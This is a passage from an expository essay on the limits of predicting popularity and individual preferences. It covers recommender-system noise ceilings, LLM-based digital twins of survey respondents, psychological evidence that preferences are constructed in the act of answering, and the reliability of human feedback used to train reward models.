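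Sunstein describes two obstacles to forecasting popularity, and more data might reduce only the first. In a talk reported by Harvard Law School, he said that people could not foresee the movements behind Barack Obama and Donald Trump because the enthusiasm was inside people's heads. Some of that enthusiasm already existed, so better surveys might have found more of it. He also described Connie Converse, a singer-songwriter who was barely recognised in her lifetime and disappeared in 1974. Decades later, a New York radio station happened to play one of her songs, and a student who heard it tracked down her brother, which led to a reissue of her music and a cult following. No study of her songs or potential audience in 1974 could have supplied the data to forecast this, because it depended on a broadcast that had not yet happened.

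Sunstein and Watts disagree partly about words. Sunstein counts even a coin toss among the things AI cannot predict for lack of data, so his "missing data" includes much of what Watts calls chance. Sunstein also said in the talk that success often results from "serendipitous factors, which no algorithm can predict". Both would expect a record company to fail if it tried to pick next decade's star from a survey of today's listeners.

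Music Lab supports a claim somewhere between theirs. It is good evidence that knowing the songs and the audience's general tastes is not enough to forecast popularity. The website assigned visitors to worlds at random as they arrived, so nobody could have known beforehand who would be first in each world. But Salganik and colleagues did not test what someone could have predicted with complete knowledge of those visitors, including their mood and what else was on their screens. The experiment therefore cannot show that the outcome was open in principle, as Watts claimed. No experiment of this kind could, because the researchers would have to put the same people back in exactly the same state and see whether they chose differently.

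Even a fully determined outcome can be impossible to forecast in practice, as in Granovetter's riot. If real markets are that sensitive to small errors in the data, Sunstein may be right that forecasts fail for lack of data, but almost perfect data would be no better than poor data.

The remaining disagreement is over how much additional data would improve forecasts. The Regulatory Review reports that Sunstein expects AI to give narrower ranges of probability as it improves, but not for every problem. This seems the safer position, because richer data about people can improve a forecast, but some of the relevant events will always happen between the forecast and the result, and social influence can make small ones matter.

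### What a low R² leaves open

Martin and colleagues argued that much of the unexplained variance on Twitter was luck, because one simple number predicted almost as well as a long list of features, so more features would probably add little. But this shows only that the features they tried overlapped. None of them measured which followers were online, what else those followers had just seen, or whether the article was any good.

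Earlier forecasts also show why a model's accuracy should not be taken as the limit of what can be forecast. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier study of Twitter that reached an R² of only 0.34. They took this as a sign that some of the error was impossible to remove, and then reached 0.48 with more data and a more powerful model. The two studies used different tweets, so better methods may not explain the whole difference, but 0.34 was clearly not the limit for forecasting retweets. There is no obvious reason to treat 0.48 as the limit either. Multiple-worlds experiments are better evidence of luck because they repeat the process, whereas a poor forecast from a single history could always be due to a flaw in the model.

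R² can also mislead because squaring the errors gives extreme cases much more weight. Suppose 999 tweets get 3 retweets each and one gets 10,000. A forecaster who predicts 3 for every tweet is exactly right 999 times but has an R² of about zero. Another who predicts 10,000 for the hit and 0 for the rest is wrong 999 times but has an R² above 0.999. The first forecaster would be more useful to ordinary users and the second to an advertiser. Martin and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and suggest that other measures might give different limits.

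A forecast with a low R² for individual items may still be accurate on average. The model in the earlier Twitter study explained only a third of the variance for individual tweets, but its average predictions matched the average results with an R² of 0.98. If the model predicted an average of ten retweets for a certain kind of tweet, tweets of that kind got about ten on average, although any one of them might get none or fifty.

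The canteen with two new dishes is an extreme case. The forecast is the same every day, a 63% chance that the better dish sells out, so it explains none of the variation between days and its R² is zero. But the forecast would be correct over many lunches, and the kitchen could use it to prepare enough of both dishes. If the two dishes seemed equally promising beforehand, a system trying to learn what the diners like should likewise be only 63% confident that the one that sold out was the better one.

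## How accurately can one person's preferences be predicted?

Whether Maria will like a film ought to be easier to predict than whether it will be a hit, because her opinion depends mostly on her, while a hit depends on how thousands of people influence one another. But her own ratings of the same film can vary. If she gives it four stars in March and three in April, a system that predicted four was right the first time and wrong the second, and a better account of her taste would not have helped it get both right.

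Much of the research on predicting one person's preferences concerns recommender systems, the programs that websites use to suggest films or products. These systems predict how people will rate things, so researchers can compare the predictions with the ratings people later give.

### Rating the same films twice

*Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) describes an early film recommender that ran by email. It predicted each person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes, using 55,000 ratings from 291 users on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers asked 100 early users to rate the same list of films again after six weeks, and 22 did. They dropped three who had evidently copied their first answers. For the other 19, the correlation between first and second ratings was 0.83.

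That number limits how accurately any recommender can predict ratings. Suppose each rating is a stable opinion plus some random noise. The two sets of ratings share only the opinions, so a correlation of 0.83 means that opinions account for 83% of the variance in ratings and noise for the other 17%. A system that knew every opinion exactly would have an R² of 0.83, and its predictions would correlate with the ratings at √0.83, or about 0.91. In principle, then, a system could predict Maria's next rating better than her last rating does, because her last rating contains noise that the system's prediction would not.

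The predictions of Hill's recommender correlated at 0.62 with people's own film ratings, compared with 0.22 for the ratings of two nationally known critics. The recommender explained 38% of the variance in people's ratings, out of a possible 83%.

Nineteen volunteers who were willing to rate a long list of films twice may be more careful than most people. But a later study, by Amatriain and colleagues in 2009, also found that the same person often gives the same item different ratings. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) describes an experiment in which people rated film trailers several times. Only 35% gave constant ratings, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more.

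### Deriving the magic barrier

By 2004, recommender systems seemed to have stopped improving. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004) observed that many new algorithms had an average error of about 0.73 stars on a five-point scale, and that older ones did about as well when properly tuned. It speculated that the field was approaching a "magic barrier" set by the natural variability of people's ratings. *Users and Noise* (Said, Jain and colleagues, 2012) expressed this idea mathematically.

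Let μ be the average rating that a person would give a film if asked many times, and let ε be the noise on one occasion, which averages zero. The rating is r = μ + ε. If a system predicts p without knowing the noise, its expected squared error is

E[(r − p)²] = (μ − p)² + 2(μ − p)E[ε] + E[ε²] = (μ − p)² + σ²

The middle term disappears because the noise averages to zero. The first term is the system's error about the person's opinion, which is zero if the system predicts exactly μ. The last term, σ², is the variance of the noise, which stays the same whatever the system predicts. The barrier is therefore σ, the lowest possible value of the root-mean-square error, which is the usual measure of a recommender's typical error.

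Nobody can observe μ, but two ratings of the same film are enough to estimate σ. Subtracting one rating from the other cancels the opinion and leaves only the two noise terms. If these are independent, their variances add to 2σ², so σ is the standard deviation of the difference divided by √2.

Suppose Maria rates 100 films a second time on a five-star scale. She gives 64 of them the same rating as before, 18 one star more and 18 one star less. The squared differences average 0.36, so the standard deviation of the differences is 0.6 stars. The noise in a single rating is 0.6/√2, or about 0.42 stars. Even a system with a perfect estimate of her opinion of every film would typically miss her rating by that much.

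Two published formulas are off by a factor of √2 here, in opposite directions. *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) measures how far each rating lies from the average of the two. This gives 0.3 for Maria, which is too low because the average is calculated from the same ratings and shares some of their noise. *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* (Bellogín, Said and de Vries) uses the whole difference between the ratings. This gives 0.6, which is too high because the difference contains the noise of both ratings. Published barriers can be compared only if they were calculated with the same formula.

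Said's team collected its data on Moviepilot, a commercial film website with more than a million users. In spring 2011, 306 of them gave 6,299 new opinions on films they had already rated. Some users were much noisier than others. Bellogín and colleagues could partly identify the noisy ones without re-ratings, from how widely a person's ratings varied among films of the same kind. When they split all of Moviepilot's users this way, the recommender's typical error was 20 points on a 100-point scale for the steadier half and 26 for the rest.

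Some of that gap has little to do with consistency of taste. A person who gives nearly every film between 60 and 70 points is easy to predict, even for a program with no information about films. A version of the measure that ignored the kind of film identified the noisy users almost as well, which suggests that the original measure partly reflected how much of the scale people used.

### Predicting a rating and knowing an opinion

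The barrier limits how accurately a system can predict Maria's next rating, but not how accurately it can estimate her opinion. If she rates a film four times and the noise is independent each time, the average of her ratings has an error of only 0.21 stars, and more ratings would reduce it further. Even with an almost exact estimate of her opinion, the system would still have an error of 0.42 stars when predicting her next rating. This is encouraging for value learning, which usually aims to find out what someone prefers and predicts their next click only as a means to that.

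Tests against single ratings also make a system look less accurate than it is. Because squared errors add, a recommender that is typically 0.5 stars away from Maria's opinions has a measured error of √(0.25 + 0.18), or about 0.66.

Noise reduces prediction accuracy most when a person likes two options almost equally. If Maria's stable opinions of two films differ by 0.3 stars and the noise in her ratings follows a bell curve, she will rate the film she likes less higher about 31% of the time. Without information about the noise, nobody can predict which film she will rate higher with more than 69% accuracy. If she likes one film two stars more than another, she will almost always rate it higher.

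What counts as noise also depends on what data the system has, as the Netflix Prize showed. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could reduce the error of its recommender by 10%. The company's own system had a typical error of about 0.95 stars, and the winning team reduced this to about 0.86 in 2009. *Netflix Prize* (2009), a blog post, reports that one contestant, Gavin Potter, found that people's ratings have inertia. Someone who has just given several films high ratings is likely to rate the next one highly too.

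A system that knows the last few ratings can predict part of what Said's model treats as noise, so its error can fall below a barrier calculated without that information. But it would have learned about Maria's mood or how she uses the rating scale, and nothing new about the film. To learn more about her taste, it would have to estimate the inertia in her ratings and subtract it.

The contest did not show whether the winners came close to the barrier. If people's noise was 0.42 stars, as in Maria's case, the winning predictions were still about three quarters of a star away from their stable opinions, so most of the error was in principle removable. The plateau of 2004 is also weak evidence of a barrier, since the algorithms may have shared a flaw.

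Close to the barrier, it is also hard to tell which system is better. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) points out that noisy ratings make both the measured errors and the estimate of the barrier uncertain. If the same people rated the same items again, the recommender that ranked best could rank worst.

### Simulated individuals

A recommender of this kind needs other people's ratings of a film before it can predict Maria's, but a language model can try to predict her answer to a question that nobody has answered yet. Researchers give the model a description of a real person, which may include their age and income, their answers to earlier surveys, or an interview, and ask it to answer as that person would. They call the result a digital twin.

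In 2024, Joon Sung Park of Stanford and colleagues built AI twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. They reported a score of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes. To calculate the score, they divided the twins' accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the twins match 68%, the score is 85%. IBM's *Meet your AI twin* incorrectly presents the score as the share of answers that the twins got right.

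Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported much less accurate predictions in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. They built each digital twin from a person's answers to about 500 questions on personality, economic preferences, reasoning and other subjects, which came to about 128,000 characters of text. They then ran 19 new studies in which people and their twins answered the same questions, on topics such as online privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.197. A correlation of that size explains about 4% of the variance in people's answers.

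Yet on a measure like Park's, these twins scored 92%, though answers picked at random would have scored 77%. Peng and colleagues also calculated accuracy, defined as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. A twin that answers 4 when the person answers 5 on a five-point scale is 75% accurate. The twins averaged 74.8%, and random answers averaged 62.9%. People repeating their own answers in an earlier survey had reached 81.7%, and dividing each average by that figure gives the scores of 92% and 77%.

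### How a twin can score 85% and know little about the person

An invented example shows how the two kinds of result fit together. Maria and her colleague Tom rate three dishes from 1 to 5, and a program predicts the canteen's average rating for both of them:

| Dish | Maria | Tom | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil soup | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Curry | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Liver | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

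Every prediction is off by half a point, which makes the program 87.5% accurate. Across the three dishes, its predictions have a correlation of 0.98 with Maria's ratings and 0.94 with Tom's. But the predictions reflect only that hardly anyone likes liver. The program predicts the same rating for both people on each dish, so its predictions don't show that Maria likes soup more than Tom does or that Tom likes curry more than she does.

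Peng and colleagues note that Park's team calculated correlations across each person's answers to many questions, while Peng's team calculated them across many people's answers to one question. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both for the same twins. The correlations across a person's answers were medium to large. Those across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

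The questions also differed. The General Social Survey is decades old, so its questions and results may be in a model's training data. Peng's team included new and unpublished studies to avoid this.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. When Peng and colleagues gave the model only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, education and party, it was almost as accurate as with the full 500 answers, and the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.37). But the extra information did improve the correlations, so accuracy is a poor way to find out whether a model can tell people apart. On one outcome, a measure of how far people felt they lacked control, the correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.56 while accuracy rose only from 89% to 91%.

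### What remains when the average answer is removed

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured how well models predict each person's departures from the average answer. They used four existing datasets with more than 400,000 participants and subtracted each question's average human answer from both the people's answers and the models' predictions. They then calculated how much of the variance in people's departures from the average the models explained.

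They also compared the models' accuracy with that of a program like the one in the canteen, which predicts the average of other people's answers for everyone:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy of model | Accuracy of average answer | Individual differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng's 19 studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Earlier survey of the same panel | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
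| American election surveys | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| 40 social-science studies | Qwen 2.5, trained on 170 other studies | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The average answer was more accurate every time. It has an advantage, because calculating it requires other people's survey answers to the same questions, which the models did not have. But the comparison shows that a model could match the average's accuracy without knowing anything about the individual.

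An earlier version of the paper reported that the models explained 3% of individual differences, against a ceiling of 54%, and these figures are often repeated. The later version uses the best of 23 combinations of model and prompt for Peng's studies, which raises the 3% to 4.4%, and puts the ceiling at 61%. These changes don't change the conclusion. The small amount the models explained was real, because when Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions to other people 10,000 times, the models never explained more than 0.03%.

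The ceiling comes from the earlier survey in the table, whose participants answered 49 of the questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. With the average answers removed, the correlation between the two occasions was 0.612. By the same reasoning as for Hill's films, stable opinions account for 61.2% of the differences between people, and no predictor could explain more than that. A person's own earlier answer explains only 37% (0.612²) because it is noisy too. The model explained 5.3%, about a seventh of what the earlier answer did.

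Ahn and colleagues also divided the stable part in two. Only 6.4% of the variance came from some people tending to give higher or lower answers in general. Another 54.8% was specific to a particular person on a particular question, like Tom's liking for curry. The model recovered about 10% of this second part, while the person's own earlier answer recovered 58%.

### The person's limit and the model's shortfall

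On these questions, about 39% of the differences between people's answers were noise, which no system could have predicted from stable opinions. The models explained about 5%. The remaining 56% was stable over four weeks, but the models missed it, so noise accounts for less than half of what they failed to predict.

It is less clear whether the models lacked information or failed to use what they had. Some evidence points to missing information. Ahn and colleagues found that the model recovered much more about individuals on ten public policy questions than on the rest, probably because facts such as a person's party are relevant to those questions. Peng's team, however, found political questions among the hardest. In Zhang and Ma's personality tests, a selection of relevant earlier answers worked nearly as well as all of them, so the choice of information given to a twin seems to matter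 more than the amount.

Peng and colleagues also tried XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, on the same personal data. It needed about 180 other people's answers to each new question to match the twins' correlation, and even with 650 its correlation stayed below 0.29. They concluded that correlations above 0.3 may be unrealistic with the data they had. This limit comes from those 500 questions and perhaps from the method, since a person's own earlier answers show that much more could be predicted.

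Some of the inaccuracy also comes from the models. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model named Chiron specifically to predict what individuals do, and it was up to 28.4% more accurate than leading general models. That improvement is relative, so it may be small in absolute terms. If it applied to the 5.3% in the table, it would raise that figure to 6.8%.

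Training of this kind does not always carry over to new questions. One version of the Qwen model in the table explained 7.6% of individual differences on the studies it had trained on but only 0.7% on new ones, which is less than GPT-4o-mini explained without this training. Newer general models have not made an obvious difference either. Peng's team also tried GPT-5 but got its best overall results from GPT-4.1. Zhang and Ma found that DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known effects in groups of people, compared with five to seven for the other models they tested, but was no more accurate about individuals. None of these experiments used the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the 5% may not be the best that AI can do.

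The twins' errors are also systematic. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of Peng's 164 outcomes, and they tended towards socially acceptable opinions and trust in technology. Twins of people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views were more accurate. A system that relied on such twins to learn what people want would therefore misjudge some groups more than others and tend to miss unusual preferences.

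Asking a digital twin the same question repeatedly does not restore the missing variety. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that answers varied between repeated runs only 12% as much as real people's answers varied in ways their descriptions did not explain. Even a larger variation between runs would not show which person holds an unusual opinion, because it would come from the model's randomness.

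The 39% attributed to the person is only an estimate. Some people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Others may really change their minds within four weeks, and the calculation counts that as noise. A retest also usually repeats the question in the same words. If the wording pushes Maria towards a certain answer, it will do so both times, and the researchers will record a stable opinion.

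## When are preferences made in the act of answering?

A retest that repeats a question word for word cannot show how much the wording affected the answer. Psychologists have therefore asked people about the same thing in different ways. Many concluded that people often construct their preferences as they answer. The evidence comes mainly from experiments on gambles, prices, political opinions and photographs of faces.

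### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Suppose someone can play one of two bets. The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 male students pairs of bets like these and asked which bet they would rather play. About an hour later, they asked the students to imagine owning a ticket for each bet and to name the lowest price they would sell it for.

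Anyone who prefers the safe bet should want more money for it. Yet 127 of the students set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Two further experiments asked for buying prices instead, or let people play for real money after careful instruction and two chances to reconsider:

| Experiment | People | Of those choosing the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Of those choosing the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
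|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary money | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary money | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real money | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness alone cannot explain this. Suppose people truly prefer the safe bet with probability p, and sometimes slip when choosing or pricing. Let a be the share of answers that favour the safe bet both times and d the share that favour the long shot both times. Let b be the share that choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher, and c the share that do the opposite. Then, whatever the error rates,

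p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

In the first experiment, a was 8.5%, b 42.5%, c 3.1% and d 45.9%, so the right-hand side is 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no combination of random slips fits these answers.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and then lowering it too little to allow for the odds. When people choose between bets, they have no such starting point, so they compare the bets feature by feature. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. People were more likely to price the long shot above the safe bet when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, but the relative size of the prizes made no difference to which bet they chose. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

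This kind of inconsistency can be exploited. Lichtenstein and Slovic also published an interview with a student who chose the safe bet three times but finally priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, buy that back for 400, and start again, gaining 150 points each round. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed their answers after a little persuasion and three after hearing about this scheme. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

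The students may still have preferred one bet to the other, because a wrong price is enough to produce a reversal. In the first experiment, their selling prices averaged $3.56 above the expected payout for long shots and 7 cents below it for safe bets. The choices may therefore have been sound and only the prices mistaken. But a system that learned from the prices would rank the long shot first, and more prices would only make it more confident. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic replicated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino and found the same reversals among experienced gamblers.

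### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

The amount people will pay for a product can also depend on an unrelated number. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They asked whether each student would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of the student's US social security number. They then asked for the most the student would pay, and the students knew that a real sale might follow. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines than for the ordinary one.

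People may not know what a keyboard costs, so the researchers also tested something without a market price. They played 132 people an unpleasant noise, asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would hear it again for 50 cents, and then let everyone name a price. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, in similar proportions, and the gap between them did not shrink over nine rounds.

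An economist who saw only one group's prices would find nothing wrong with them. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the first answer is partly arbitrary and later answers are consistent with it. In another experiment, people who were shown the sums 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order, asked for 45 cents to hear the last of three noises. Those shown the same sums in reverse asked for 63 cents. Their prices were path-dependent, much like download counts in Music Lab, although no one in this experiment had seen anyone else's choices.

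People's dislike of the noise seems to have been steadier than the price they put on it. When they ranked the noise among 11 annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the number they had started from had no detectable effect on its rank. The way they converted annoyance into money was unstable. This suggests that a system can learn more reliably from comparisons than from prices or scores. However, many of the comparisons people made consistently were easy, such as a long noise against a short one.

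Later experiments have found smaller effects. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the starting number and the price, so the number explained about 7% of the variance. The correlations for the original six products ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reproduced the effect in three experiments but also describes failures, including one with six similar products and one with unpleasant experiences. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, defended the original noise experiment, arguing that the relative effect in a failed replication was about as large as in the original.

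Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) found no anchoring effect in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*. Each of their 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. Those with higher rolls asked for 6.07 euros on average and those with lower rolls for 5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

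The die may explain the result, because nobody could mistake the roll for a hint about the wine. When Ioannidis and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments with real stakes, they found a clear effect where people might have taken the number as informative and none where it was plainly random, though only two papers, including their own, were in the second group. In two earlier experiments, 34% and 15% of participants said they had considered even their social security numbers informative. Li and colleagues, who count such numbers as random, still found an average correlation of 0.21.

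The most likely explanation is that people who are unsure what something is worth will use almost any number that might be a clue. This is less strange than being influenced by a number they know is meaningless, but it still implies that they had no firm price in mind, or they would not have needed a clue.

### Opinions that change when nothing else does

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse concluded that many Americans who were interviewed about policy had no opinion and answered more or less at random. Interviewers had asked the same people the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, when tossing a coin would have given 10. You would get the same result if 30% of the public held fixed views and 70% tossed a coin.

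The correlations between people's answers were almost the same over four years as over two. If the answers had differed because people changed their minds, the correlations should have kept falling. Changes of mind that reduced a correlation to 0.4 after two years would, at the same rate, have reduced it to about 0.16 after four.

Party loyalty was far more stable than any opinion on policy, and opinions on school desegregation were more stable than those on foreign aid. The least stable answers were about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and utilities, which is a classic question for people who follow politics closely.

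Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed inconsistent answers to the questions instead of the public. He estimated how much inconsistency vague wording would cause and found that it accounted for nearly all of what Converse had seen. But vague wording does not easily explain why a single question about party loyalty gets answers as stable as a scale built from 25 questions. Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever is on their mind. Someone asked about foreign aid might think of famine one day and taxes the next. Such a person does not lack an opinion but has reasons on both sides.

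Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, attribute much of the instability in survey answers to randomness in how people decide, and think that neither missing opinions nor bad questions are the main cause. Across 53 surveys, they asked people the same two-option question twice, usually with only a few other questions in between. On average, 23% changed their answer. In earlier surveys of this design, none of the 9,472 participants mentioned noticing a repeated question. Improving the wording of four questions did not significantly change how often people switched. Most of the questions asked people to choose between two options described by lists of features, so many of the choices may have been close.

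A switching rate of 23% could arise if 46% of people tossed a coin and the rest never changed their answer, or if everyone had a real leaning and followed it 87% of the time. Asking a third time would not distinguish these cases, because about 35% of people would fail to give three matching answers in either one. Asking a fourth time would, since 17% of people would split their answers two against two in the first case, compared with 8% in the second.

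Random-utility models describe a public of the second kind. In these models, each option has a stable average appeal to a person plus a part that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever option appeals most at that moment. If Maria picks soup over curry 75% of the time, soup has the higher average appeal, though not by much. The Bradley-Terry formula puts the gap at the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, and that training an AI system on them can be reasonable.

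They object that the same 75% can come from something other than a weak preference, such as a habit of ticking the first box on forms that usually list soup first. Varying the order evenly would expose such a habit. Random variation also cannot explain the reversals between bets, because most went in the same direction.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenters secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. The researchers called this choice blindness. When a later study reversed people's answers to moral questions, they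 noticed a larger share of the changes, but still only between 33% and 50%.

Missing a swap is a failure of attention or memory, and a person can prefer one face while forgetting which one they picked. Some people may also have noticed the swap without saying so, since pupil measurements suggest hidden awareness in some cases. The stronger evidence for constructed preferences is that people partly adopted the switched answers as their own. Wu reports that people given the wrong face tended to favour it in later choices, and that secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

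Some preferences are probably more likely than others to be made in the act of answering. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which making a choice changed people's preferences mainly when those preferences were initially weak or uncertain.

The experiments also give reason to be cautious about people's explanations. Wu describes an older study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by differences that did not exist. Asking for reasons may make people think harder about an issue, as Macy and colleagues suspected, but a fluent reason is weak evidence that someone had the preference before answering. Wu has since found choice blindness among people who compare AI answers.

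### Tastes that people have yet to discover

The economist Charles Plott was more optimistic. His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people do have consistent preferences but need practice and real incentives to find out what they are, so odd answers in a first experiment are weak evidence of what experienced people prefer. Plott knew the contrary evidence well, having produced some of it himself. In 1979 he and David Grether had tried to eliminate the reversals between bets by paying people according to their answers, but the reversals persisted.

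If people are discovering what they already prefer, those who start from different numbers should end up with similar prices. Ariely's listeners did not, even in an auction where each group of six to eight people could see one another's bids. Bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started from 10 cents earned 8 cents per noise, while those that had started from $1 earned 59 cents. The experiment lasted about 25 minutes, though, and Plott's claim may apply only after longer experience.

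Ioannidis and colleagues let their participants trade the wine. After trading, the average gap between a person's price and their trading group's original average fell from 2.06 euros to 1.64. People may have been discovering what the wine was worth to them, but they may also have been conforming, or using other traders' offers to guess the shop price. Agreement within a market is weak evidence of an underlying taste, since Ariely's groups also came to agree, each on a different price.

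Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, argued that people can have dispositions towards things they have never encountered. Maria's palate may already determine that she will hate a stew of fermented beans, although no form could reveal this before she tastes it. She made up the six she gave it while filling in the form, but she may still have had a disposition to discover. Music Lab fits this idea, since its visitors had never heard the songs, yet the songs' average order was much the same in both versions.

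This suggests that a system learning about food or music should offer a sample before asking for a rating. That would help less with a new political issue, where there may be nothing to sample. In the survey by Macy and colleagues, similar people took opposite sides on the same issue in different worlds, which is hard to explain if each person already had a settled disposition.

### What makes an answer stable

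Familiarity is one of the better predictors of whether people have a preference before they are asked. In the experiments that Ioannidis and colleagues reviewed, starting numbers affected the prices people gave for unfamiliar goods more than for familiar ones, at least when people could take the number as a hint. Converse's respondents also gave the most stable answers about political parties, which most of them knew, and about groups of people they could easily picture.

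Experience helps less reliably. Ariely's listeners heard the noise before naming any price and, on average, several more times afterwards, but the gap between the two groups' prices remained. The casino's customers also reversed their preferences despite their experience of gambling. Practice seems most likely to help when each decision has a result that shows the person whether it was a mistake. People who buy a bad lunch find out when they eat it, but Ariely's listeners got no result that could show them whether 60 cents was too much to ask for hearing the noise.

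Strongly felt preferences should also be steadier, and research on how choices change later preferences suggests that they are. But people's reports of how strongly they feel can be misleading. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked their students to rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. Students who chose the safe bet but then put a higher price on the long shot had rated the strength of their choice at 3.10 on average, about the same as the 3.06 average for students who stayed consistent.

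Real consequences have only a modest effect. Reversals were less common among the 14 students who played for money than among the 173 who did not, but the 14 had also received far more instruction and several chances to reconsider. Li and colleagues found that starting numbers had smaller effects in studies where every participant had money at stake (an average correlation of 0.16) than in studies without incentives (0.31), but the difference was no longer discernible once they allowed for other features of the studies.

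Because none of these signs is enough alone, the best evidence comes from testing the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues list four marks of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person does, and fits with the person's related attitudes. Ariely's students might have passed several of these tests, since their prices were orderly and they were prepared to spend real money. Their prices were partly arbitrary, but this showed only because the researchers gave different students different starting numbers. A system that always asks the same way could collect consistent answers for years without detecting how many depended on the way it asked.

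## Does the feedback used to train AI models record real preferences?

An annotator usually compares two chatbot answers only once, and reward models learn from many thousands of these single judgements. The data therefore don't show whether the annotator would have chosen differently the next day, or if the question had been worded differently. Researchers have recently tried some of the psychologists' tests on annotators.

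### Swapping the chosen answer

Wu repeated the choice-blindness experiment with chatbot answers instead of faces. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgements from the AI company Anthropic. For ten of the pairs, Wu then showed the person their chosen answer alone on a new page and asked why they preferred it. For four of those ten, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead.

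People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's nickname, the "morning star", to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu argues that the experiment undermines the assumption that annotators have stable preferences. The experiment suggests that people hold such preferences weakly, but it does not by itself show that any label was wrong. The website recorded each choice before the swap, so all 200 labels matched what people had picked, and a reward model trained on them would have learned from their real choices.

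It is easy to exaggerate how weakly people held their preferences. In 69 of the 200 cases, the reason people gave fitted their original answer, not the one on the screen. In 42 cases it fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. Counting the 18 objections, people showed some trace of their original choice about twice as often as they adopted the replacement.

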